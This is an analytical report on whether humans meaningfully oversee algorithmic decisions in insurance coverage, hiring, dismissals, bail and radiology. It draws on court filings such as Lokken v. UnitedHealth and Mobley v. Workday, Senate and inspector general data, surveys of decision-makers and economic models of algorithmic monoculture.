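In May 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin with a Medicare Advantage plan from a UnitedHealth company, broke his leg and ankle. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it covered his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July but not the care that followed.

The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges the rest of his story. Lokken had spent a month without physical activity while his bones healed. He had received two and a half weeks of physical therapy when UnitedHealth told him that more days in the facility were not medically necessary. His therapist's notes recorded weakness and reduced movement. The company rejected his appeal, pointing out that he could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. His family paid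 $12,000 to $14,000 a month, roughly $150,000 in all, until he died a year later.

His estate and several other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth Group, its insurance arm and naviHealth, a subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay. They allege that a program called nH Predict, rather than a doctor, decided when coverage ended.

### What nH Predict estimates and who decides

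According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy they will get there and how far they will recover. It also estimates how likely the patient is to return to hospital and what help they will need afterwards. The plaintiffs allege that it makes these estimates by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients.

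The company denies that these estimates decide coverage. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan discharges and to help decide when to next review whether a stay is still necessary.

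Even on this account, the software has some influence. If it projects 14 days for one patient and 25 for another, a coordinator who follows the projections will question the first stay earlier. The physician sees only the cases that coordinators send her. She may judge each of them fairly without learning of a similar patient whose stay nobody questioned.

The plaintiffs allege that the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections. They rely on reporting by the health news site STAT. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* traces the target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. UnitedHealth denies both allegations.

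A target of that kind would leave coordinators very little room for judgement. Suppose the company applied it to each coordinator's total, and one coordinator had 50 patients with projected stays of 17 days each. Her margin would be 8.5 days, which is 1% of the projected total of 850. If one patient needed nine extra days, she would miss the target unless others left early. She could still extend any one stay, but each extension would make the next one harder to justify to her manager.

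Patients would have trouble detecting any of this. The plaintiffs allege that staff refuse requests for nH Predict reports, saying the reports are proprietary. One plaintiff, Glennette Kell, says she asked after each coverage denial which doctor had made the decision and never got a name. She appealed the first denial to an independent reviewer and won, but she had received a second denial the day before the win. She lost her appeal of that denial two weeks later. When her doctor referred her to a nursing facility again after another operation, she allegedly went home instead because she expected more denials.

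### What the court has decided so far

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say that software made them. A victory for the plaintiffs would therefore show that the company broke that promise, but not that Lokken needed more therapy.

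The sides then fought over documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which magistrate judge Shannon Elkins signed on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records on:

- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted from it, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions;
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care;
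- the savings it expected on such care when it bought naviHealth;
- its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the program.

It must also identify the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients, but it doesn't have to disclose the program's source code, underlying data or medical guidelines. Those exclusions matter less in this dispute than they may seem to, because the code might show how the program arrives at 17 days, but the pay and discipline records are more likely to show what happened to a coordinator who allowed 25 days.

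The judge did not rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply, but she extended the deadline to 29 April after the company's lawyers cited the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports.

In one of the latest filings, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that everyone in the proposed class overpaid for insurance because software made decisions that they had paid for clinicians to make. UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September allowed it to add that defence and gave the plaintiffs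 until 14 October to name their experts. In its answer three days later, UnitedHealth Group noted that the court had not certified a class, so the case did not yet cover anyone beyond the named plaintiffs.

### What Senate investigators found

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage. The majority's staff, who were critics of the companies, selected the documents in its report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), but the refusal rates come from the companies' own data. These rates are for prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before a patient is admitted.

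| UnitedHealthcare's refusals of requests | 2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 12.6% | +11.2 points |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 71.4% | +27.8 points |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 83.7% | +30.0 points |
| All care of any kind | 7.3% | 7.6% | +0.3 points |

Refused requests for nursing facility care rose from about 3,000 a year to about 34,000, but a regulator who saw only the overall refusal rate would have noticed little change. The investigators point out that 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare.

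The figures don't show that nH Predict caused the increase in refusals. Refusals rose by more percentage points for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the program. Judge Elkins accepted that claim in her ruling on documents because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against it. The table is therefore better evidence that the company became stricter about expensive care than that the algorithm was the cause.

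An internal naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the program decided admissions. UnitedHealth Group says in its court filing that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of these reviews since May 2023, which implies that they used it before then.

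In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee discussed a different model, which sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those that needed a human. According to the minutes, the model had made reviews faster in testing and had increased refusals, because it found evidence for refusal that the original reviewers had missed. The increase alone can't show whether the decisions got better. The explanation in the minutes may well be true, and finding overlooked facts should change some decisions, but a tool that looked mainly for reasons to refuse would also increase refusals.

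CVS's documents clearly show that the company considered its own costs when judging which errors were worse. It tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that CVS thought it should refuse. CVS also gave lower priority to a plan to require fewer prior authorisations, because the plan would have reduced its savings too much.

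All three companies told the investigators that only humans could issue final refusals, and the investigators accepted that this may be "true as a technical matter". They found evidence that some insurers may be pressing reviewers to follow the software's recommendations, but they relied on press reports for the most serious examples. In 2026 two senators asked the three companies for more records, including any policies to keep software from unduly influencing clinicians, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

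### The alleged 90% error rate

The best-known claim in the Lokken case is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", which UnitedHealth denies. The plaintiffs base the figure on their belief that more than 90% of the refusals patients appeal are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

If 0.2% of refusals were appealed and 90% of appeals succeeded, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed and 20 would fail. The other 99,800 refusals would be untested. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the untested refusals were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. The 90% applies only to the appealed refusals and is almost no help in estimating how many of the rest were wrong. The 0.2% also comes from a study of a different market, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces in 2021.

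The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has since published better numbers in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. The reversal rate was 97% for refusals issued by naviHealth. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's). For inpatient rehabilitation, patients appealed about a third of refusals and insurers reversed 43% of those, Healthcare Dive reports.

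The table applies each set of rates to 100,000 refusals. It counts every reversed refusal as wrong and every upheld one as right.

| Rates used | Appealed | Reversed | Never tested | Possible share of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' allegations | 200 | 180 | 99,800 | 0.2% to 99.98% |
| Nursing facility admissions | 18,000 | 17,100 | 82,000 | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation admissions | about 33,000 | about 14,000 | about 67,000 | 14% to 81% |

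The inspector general's figures are much more damaging than the plaintiffs', even though the reversal rate is similar, because so many more people appealed. At least 17% of all nursing facility refusals were overturned on appeal. If the refusals that weren't appealed were wrong half as often as those that were, about 56% of all refusals would have been wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would mean the other refusals were more often correct. But very sick patients with no family nearby may be the least able to appeal, and some of them will have had strong cases. A reversal can also result from new paperwork, so the first reviewer may have made a reasonable decision with the information she had.

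The inspector general's data don't measure the effect of nH Predict. The company says coordinators had stopped using it for admissions a year before the period the data cover. If so, naviHealth's staff were refusing admissions without the program, and those refusals were nearly always overturned when appealed. Lokken's dispute was also about ending a stay rather than admission, and those appeals may go differently. Three of the plaintiffs, including Kell, describe at least six first appeals against the end of coverage that independent reviewers rejected, and one that succeeded.

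Measuring nH Predict's own error rate would require comparing the projected number of days with the number each patient needed. The number needed is hard to observe if the projection affects when coverage ends. A patient who can't pay $12,000 a month will go home when the insurer stops paying, and if that happens on the projected day, the projection will look perfect in the records.

### Cigna's signatures

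Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica reported on a much simpler system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether a test or treatment is on the company's list for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor signs the refusal. Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to do fifty.

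The reporters calculated from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total was about 100 hours. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one full-time doctor.

Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine tests and doesn't stop anyone from getting care, because the review comes after treatment. The patient may still get a bill. If matching two codes needs no medical judgement, as Cigna could also argue, then 1.2 seconds is enough for the review, but the doctor's signature adds nothing to it. A patient who reads that a medical director found her test unnecessary will still reasonably think that a doctor considered her case.

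Several lawsuits followed the report, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of one proceed because the plan's wording required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. As in Lokken's case, the patients' best argument is about what the insurer promised. Cigna is still fighting a case over PxDx, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. ProPublica's figures come from company records, but no court had found them to be fact when the judge let the case proceed.

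### Mobley v. Workday

The leading hiring case is against Workday, a vendor of screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software and that all of them turned him down. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his main claims proceed. Her reasoning was roughly this:

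1. Federal discrimination law applies to an employer's agents as well as to the employer.
2. A company can be an agent if an employer hands over to it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.
3. Mobley alleges that Workday's software recommends some applicants and rejects others, and doesn't just apply criteria that the employer has fixed.
4. If that is true, Workday can be liable as an agent.

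She contrasted this with sorting applicants in a spreadsheet, where the employer delegates nothing to the company that made the software. She also dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally and rejected the theory that it was an employment agency.

Under the ruling, the more of the decision a recruiter actually makes, the weaker the case that the employer delegated it to Workday. Workday, like the employer, therefore has a reason to say that the recruiter made the decision, whether or not she had time to read the application.

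In one of Mobley's examples, he applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. A recruiter probably didn't read the application at that hour, but that doesn't show that a model scored him. The employer could have set a yes-or-no question, such as whether he had a certain licence, that led to the same result. The software would then be more like a spreadsheet, applying the employer's rule.

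The number of rejections is weaker evidence than it looks. If applicants had a 2% chance at each job and the decisions were independent, about 13% of those who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected from all of them. At a 5% chance, fewer than 1% would. So the number is suspicious only if Mobley was a fairly strong candidate for most of those jobs.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, so other applicants aged 40 or over could receive notice and join. At this stage Mobley had to show only that the applicants' situations were similar enough to consider together. Workday had told the judge that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. In July Lin included applicants screened with HiredScore, a tool Workday had bought.

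Neither the 2024 ruling nor the 2025 ones found that the software disadvantaged older applicants. To prove that it did, the plaintiffs would need to compare how often it recommended similarly qualified applicants over and under 40. They would also need to show that the recommendations affected who advanced, which may vary by employer. Recruiters who ignored the recommendations might have rejected the same people without them.

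### Amazon's automatic dismissals

A worker at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore claimed that the company had fired them for legally protected activity. In a 2018 letter to the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, a lawyer for Amazon answered that the company's system tracks each worker's productivity and automatically generates warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at that warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year.

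When The Verge published the letter in 2019, Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process and denied that an automatic system dismisses anyone. The letter counts as an admission because the company's own lawyer wrote it. But describing the system as automatic helped Amazon at the time, because software that uses only productivity data can't retaliate against a troublemaker, and emphasising the supervisors helped it a year later.

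Both descriptions could be accurate. The system may issue dismissals by default but let supervisors stop them, much as VioGén's risk level stands unless a Spanish police officer raises it. A supervisor who is busy or has to explain every exception can then dismiss a worker by doing nothing. Amazon gave no figures on how often supervisors stepped in, so it is unclear how many jobs the right to override saved, if any.

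### Targets, time and missing information

In the insurance cases and at Amazon, a person can formally disagree with the software, but the reported obstacles to doing so differ. A naviHealth coordinator allegedly had a target to meet, Cigna's doctors reportedly had about a second per case and no patient file, and an Amazon supervisor had to interrupt a process that was already running.

These problems need different fixes. Giving Cigna's doctors five minutes per claim would achieve little if they still didn't open the file, because they couldn't tell from the screen which refusals were wrong. Access to the full medical record wouldn't help a coordinator much if her manager counted the extra days against her. Pay and discipline records can show whether staff were held to a target, and the plaintiffs in Lokken's case obtained an order for such records. Timestamps on decisions, which most companies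 presumably keep, would be enough to show a time limit.

Reviewers can also face this pressure without software. In 2021, Humana used presentations to remind reviewers that long-term hospitals were a "high-cost intervention" and to teach them how to explain refusals to the patients' doctors. The company's refusal rate for those hospitals was 54% higher in 2022 than in 2020. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not establish how much Humana used predictive software to refuse requests. If training and templates alone caused the increase, switching off an algorithm would not have made those patients' reviews fairer.

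## Surveys and interviews with decision-makers and those affected

Company records can show that a manager set a target, but researchers have to ask staff whether they still felt free to disagree. The answers differ by profession. Judges are fairly open about using risk scores to protect themselves politically. Recruiters mostly say they are in control, but describe rarely checking the software's output. Job applicants want a human to decide, but they also want a way to challenge the result.

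### Judges who cite the score when it helps

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023, 44% of those who held pretrial hearings in four large US courts. Esthappan asked open questions, such as "when do you find risk scores more or less useful?", and also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said he tries to find out why a defendant's score is high and whether he agrees with it. But he relies on the score most when he has run into court without preparing and can't easily check it. He then skips the file and goes straight to the score.

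Judge Garcia rejected a high risk score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched a public defender cite another client's low score. Garcia interrupted and ordered the client detained because the case involved a gun with a high-capacity magazine.

Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes uses a score to justify a bond when the victim wants the defendant locked up. Judges in two of the four courts faced re-election, and several feared a news story about someone they had released. They described no similar penalty for jailing someone who would have behaved if released.

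Hall follows the tool only when it agrees with his own judgement, but he still relies on it, because without the score he might have given in to the victim. The score affects what he dares to do more than what he believes. This fits Albright's finding that a lenient recommendation makes leniency less risky for a judge. In a count of overrides, Hall and the hurried Brown would both appear as judges who followed the tool, although only Brown let it replace his own reading of the case.

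Selective use also makes a decision harder to contest. A defence lawyer who proves that a score is wrong may remove only the judge's public justification, not the real reason for the decision. Esthappan concludes that judges mostly cite scores to legitimise harsh conditions. Hall's example points the other way. The study didn't measure outcomes, so it can't show whether selective use makes bail harsher overall.

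In an earlier national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. This is consistent with the mid-Atlantic records, in which judges followed 82% of recommendations. But the decisions of commissioners in Dane County matched about 70% of recommendations they had never seen, so much of this agreement would probably occur without a tool.

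Some apparent disagreement has little to do with judgement. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of Pennsylvania judges, found that they left a sentencing tool unused for organisational reasons rather than out of distrust. These reasons were local habits about pre-sentence reports, changes the state's sentencing commission had made to the tool after years of resistance, and problems getting the information to judges. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in eight US jurisdictions, points out that the officers who administer these tools can also override them before the judge does.

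### Recruiters who feel in control

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiters between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI. Most said they alone made the hiring decisions. Yet one said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it.

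She has a point, since whoever sets the criteria for a thousand applications has a lot of influence over them. But she can't correct a misread résumé that she never opens, or make an exception for an applicant whose unusual career calls for one. Colorado's definition of meaningful review, which requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, would exclude what she does.

Software also shaped decisions before anyone had applied, because recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics. One director said his team used an AI-written rubric without noticing that the seventh item didn't belong, which led to inappropriate rankings. Another recruiter, who passes AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager, said people very rarely go back to the transcript. Colorado's exemption for tools that only summarise or organise information could leave some of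 these uses outside the state's law.

Recruiters did not always choose to use AI. One said that her company had made using it a corporate goal, and others worried about falling behind. Many had also come to distrust polished résumés, which they suspected chatbots had written, and relied on gut instinct instead. An applicant whose experience really matches the advertisement may now look suspicious, so more human control might not help her if it means recruiters relying on instinct.

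Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 19 recruited from 560 they approached on LinkedIn and three found through contacts, so the sample is unlikely to be typical. But recruiters had good reason to present themselves as careful, which makes their admissions about not checking more believable. Their accounts also fit the laboratory results of Wilson and colleagues, whose participants could dismiss a tool's advice as unimportant and still follow its bias.

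### Clinicians who distrust the software

Radiologists sound much more sceptical. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national US teleradiology practice. All had access to software that marks possible bleeding in the brain.

| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
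|---|---|
| "I trust the AI output when it agrees with my own interpretation." | 50.8% |
| "I trust the AI output when it conflicts with my initial impression." | 3.1% |
| "I feel legally vulnerable if I override an AI recommendation." | 32.3% |
| "Frequent false positive alerts make me second-guess my decisions." | 30.8% |

Distrusting the software's alerts can be reasonable when a condition is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software marks 27 of them along with 5% of the other scans. About 49 of its 76 alerts are then false. A radiologist who sees no bleed on a marked scan will usually be right.

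Radiologists can distrust an alert and still act on it. Nearly a third felt legally exposed if they overrode the software, and some comments described unnecessary consultations after false alarms. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* had similar worries about disagreeing with AI in psychiatry. Fear of having to explain an override in court limits doctors' independence even when they think the software is poor.

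The 3.1% figure also seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment, in which even very experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. One explanation is that the experiment began with ten correct suggestions, whereas the surveyed radiologists were used to false alarms. Another is that people don't notice how much a suggestion affects them. A survey can't distinguish the two, because it measures only the influence radiologists are aware of.

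For *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Fifteen wanted to keep human oversight, and seven mentioned over-reliance on AI, typically as a future risk. One compared trainees who always have AI to people who learn to drive only automatic cars. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that over-reliance may become a problem within three months, though in another specialty.

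In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 16 of 20 interviewees said an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any AI-advised decision. Eleven would trust a tool if it suggested a familiar course of action. One GP wouldn't double-check it at all, because checking would "sort of do away with the value of it". His reasoning is sound as far as time is concerned, and it shows why a hospital can learn little about how much clinicians will check from their support for oversight in principle.

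An intention to override AI alerts isn't a good sign of freedom either. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* describes a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital in early 2025. The nurses most inclined to override alerts felt least safe speaking up in their teams. This inclination was most strongly associated with fatigue from too many alerts, so some nurses may simply have been tired of them.

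### Physicians on insurers' software

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,000 practising physicians in December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*. Six in ten were concerned that AI might further increase refusals of care. Only 24% said that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently reviewed refusals made on medical grounds.

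These answers are better evidence of physicians' experience with insurers than of AI's effect, because a doctor who receives a refusal usually can't tell whether software was involved. *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials* (Lubell, 2025) reports that 61% of physicians in the previous survey feared that unregulated AI was increasing refusals. The article's introduction states this fear as fact, saying that AI tools "systematically deny" necessary care. The AMA also has a stake in the result, since it campaigns against these approval requirements.

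Physicians' accounts of appeals are more useful because physicians take part in them. Only 20% said they always appealed, and 67% cited doubts about success as a reason for not appealing. Yet in the inspector general's data, insurers reversed 95% of the refusals of nursing facility admission that were appealed. Physicians may appeal only their strongest cases, or they may be too pessimistic, in which case some patients lose care that an appeal would have won.

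### A human decision or a way to answer back

People who object to automated decisions may dislike machines, or they may want a chance to respond. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tried to separate these two motives. They registered their plan in June 2026 and recruited 1,919 US job seekers through Prolific. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and answered the question "Which system would you prefer to be evaluated by?" The researchers varied each feature of the systems randomly and independently.

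| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
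| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

Applicants cared about who decides, but an appeal still mattered to them when a human was already making the decision. Wanting recourse is therefore more than a dislike of machines. Wang and colleagues also tested whether people want an appeal only to correct mistakes:

1. If so, an appeal should be worth more when mistakes are more common.
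2. Applicants valued it about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified people.
3. So they seem to value an appeal partly for other reasons, such as respect.

Lower error rates strongly affected applicants' choices, so they hadn't simply ignored them. But they may have doubted that an appeal would work in a bad system, or taken the option to appeal as a sign that the system was better than stated. Other applicants, like Ana, the payroll applicant whom a fair recruiter would also have rejected, wanted someone to consider them, but that doesn't settle whether she has a right to it.

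The separation is incomplete because both the appeal and the opt-out led to a human. Only the explanation gave individual applicants something without involving another person. A clearer test would offer some applicants an appeal to a second machine that reads their objections and can reverse the result.

Applicants also barely distinguished between the two systems in which a human decides. Having AI screen applicants first was only 3 points less popular than having it merely make suggestions, even though no human considers the applicants it screens out. An employer could therefore gain most of the approval that comes with human involvement while still letting AI alone reject applicants, as it would under full automation.

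Older experiments cited by Wang and colleagues found that people judge a decision fairer if they can speak, even when it is too late to change the result. In a 2023 lending experiment, adding a human supervisor made no difference to perceived fairness, although people valued explanations and the chance to contest the decision. In another experiment, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. The chance to speak may also matter in job interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes research on whether two-way communication helps explain why people perceive fairness and control differently in highly automated interviews.

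### Patients and the public

Some people prefer a human for reasons other than accuracy. Of roughly 1,500 breast clinic patients surveyed in *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, 66.9% rejected AI as the only reader of their mammogram, and 66.1% preferred a radiologist even if AI were more accurate. Patients weren't told how much more accurate the AI would be, and some may not have believed it would be more accurate at all. Most accepted a radiologist and AI together, which is close to the arrangement in the Swedish screening trial.

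That preference can reverse when the doctor and the AI disagree. In the online experiment reported in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, participants penalised radiologists who recommended less testing than the AI but did not, on average, penalise those who recommended more. So a doctor who correctly dismisses a false alarm from the AI may lose the patient's confidence as well as fear a lawsuit.

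The wider public is wary of AI even as an assistant. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a US survey in which 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final decision, and 26% would allow this for parole. In the same survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants.

### What people say, choose and know

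Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet 78% of applicants in the Philippine trial chose an AI interviewer when given the choice. The two results are compatible, because the applicants in the trial knew a human would decide, came from another country and wanted a particular job. But the contrast shows that general unease about AI in hiring is a poor guide to what someone will do when applying.

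Applying to an employer that uses AI does not necessarily mean approving of AI hiring. In Wang and colleagues' study, job seekers rated their intention to apply to such employers at 3.24 out of 5 on average, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at only 2.85. People who need work may accept a hiring process they think is wrong.

Many applicants also don't know how their applications were assessed. In Pew's survey, only half of recent applicants were at all aware of AI's role in hiring. In 2026 the ICO said that its focus groups suggested jobseekers didn't always know how employers used AI and automation. An applicant may blame AI for a rejection that came from a simple yes-or-no question, or blame a recruiter who never saw her application. This research provides even less information about defendants. Esthappan interviewed judges, prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, but not the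 people whose scores they were discussing.

Employers could get better evidence than an opinion survey provides. They could tell a random sample of rejected applicants that software had scored them, offer a review, and count how many asked for one and how many results changed.

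## Models and data on many employers using the same algorithm

An applicant who thinks one employer's software misjudged her can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if the next employer uses the same software, or different software that makes the same mistakes. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. In some economic models, a shared algorithm harms employers more than it harms applicants. In one vendor's records, some applicants receive more rejections than chance would predict, but it is hard to tell how much of this is the software's fault.

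### Two companies and three candidates

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that an algorithm can be more accurate than any company's recruiters and still lead to worse hiring when every company uses it. Their model works like this:

1. Several candidates apply to two companies, and each company will hire one of them. Some candidates would be worth more than others, but neither company knows exactly how much.
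2. Each company ranks the candidates with its own recruiter or with the algorithm. The two recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes but gives both companies the same ranking.
3. Chance decides which company hires first. It takes the candidate at the top of its ranking, and the other company takes the highest-ranked candidate who is left.

In an invented example, candidates A and B would do the job well and C would do it badly. A recruiter ranks C first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm is somewhat better, and ranks C first 10% of the time, second 45% and last 45%. Both order A and B at random.

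If both companies use recruiters, the one that hires first gets a good candidate 80% of the time. The second company always gets a good candidate if the first hired C. If C is still available, the second company's recruiter prefers C to the remaining good candidate 40% of the time. The second company therefore gets a good candidate in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% of cases. Each company is equally likely to hire first, so each gets a good candidate 74% of the time on average.

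If both companies use the algorithm, the one that hires first gets a good candidate 90% of the time. The other has to take the algorithm's second choice, which is C 45% of the time, so it gets a good candidate only 55% of the time. The average is 72.5%. The table shows a company's chance of a good hire for every combination.

| | Other company uses a recruiter | Other company uses the algorithm |
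|---|---|---|
| Company uses a recruiter | 74% | 72% |
| Company uses the algorithm | 82% | 72.5% |

Each company does better using the algorithm, whatever the other company does, so both adopt it. Both then do worse than if the algorithm had never existed, because the company that hires second no longer gets an independent evaluation of the candidates.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of recruiter accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings put different candidates at the top, the candidate a ranking puts first must on average be better than the one it puts second. Second, the company that hires second must be better off when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions. In another standard model, sharing a ranking makes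 no difference, and in at least one case with 15 candidates a company does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

The losses are often small. In one of their three-candidate examples, the companies' hires are worth about 4% less. In an example with three companies and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. A much more accurate algorithm also makes up for the lost variety. If the algorithm in the invented example ranked C last 60% of the time, both companies could share it and average 80%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

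### Larger markets

Candidates in the two-company model accept whatever job they get. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) lets applicants choose among many employers. Employers can't observe an applicant's true value, so they rely on an estimate with some error. Under monoculture they all use the same estimate, and otherwise each makes its own. Each employer makes offers to everyone whose estimate is above its cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoffs are set at the level that just fills the jobs.

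When employers assess applicants separately, an applicant needs only one of them to rate her highly. This is like judging students by their best mark across many tests. A weak student may beat a strong one on any single test, but with enough tests the strong student's best mark will almost certainly be higher, provided that extreme flukes are rare. Employers who each judge rather badly can therefore together hire almost only the strongest applicants. If they all use the same algorithm, each applicant gets only one assessment, so there are no others to offset its errors.

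Applicants do better on average under monoculture, because anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every employer and can take her favourite job. The number of people without a job stays the same, because the number of jobs is fixed. Strong applicants whom the shared algorithm happens to underrate do worse, since separate employers would almost certainly have found them. Monoculture also reduces the advantage of people with the time and money to send out many applications, because each extra application no longer brings a new judgement.

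These results assume that all employers want the same qualities. If one employer wants a careful clerk and another a persuasive one, a shared score could hurt applicants who suit a particular employer. Peng and Garg also leave out the possibility that a shared algorithm spreads the same racial or social bias across the whole market.

### Exclusion as a wrong

The philosophers Creel and Hellman don't think an employer wrongs applicants merely by using an arbitrary rule. An employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces damages its own business, but it doesn't owe applicants a well-run business. (Rejecting people for their race wrongs them for other reasons.) Their view changes when many employers apply the same rule:

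1. Exclusion from a large share of the jobs in a field limits a person's life so much that it needs a justification.
2. A rule that helps employers find good workers provides some justification, though perhaps not enough.
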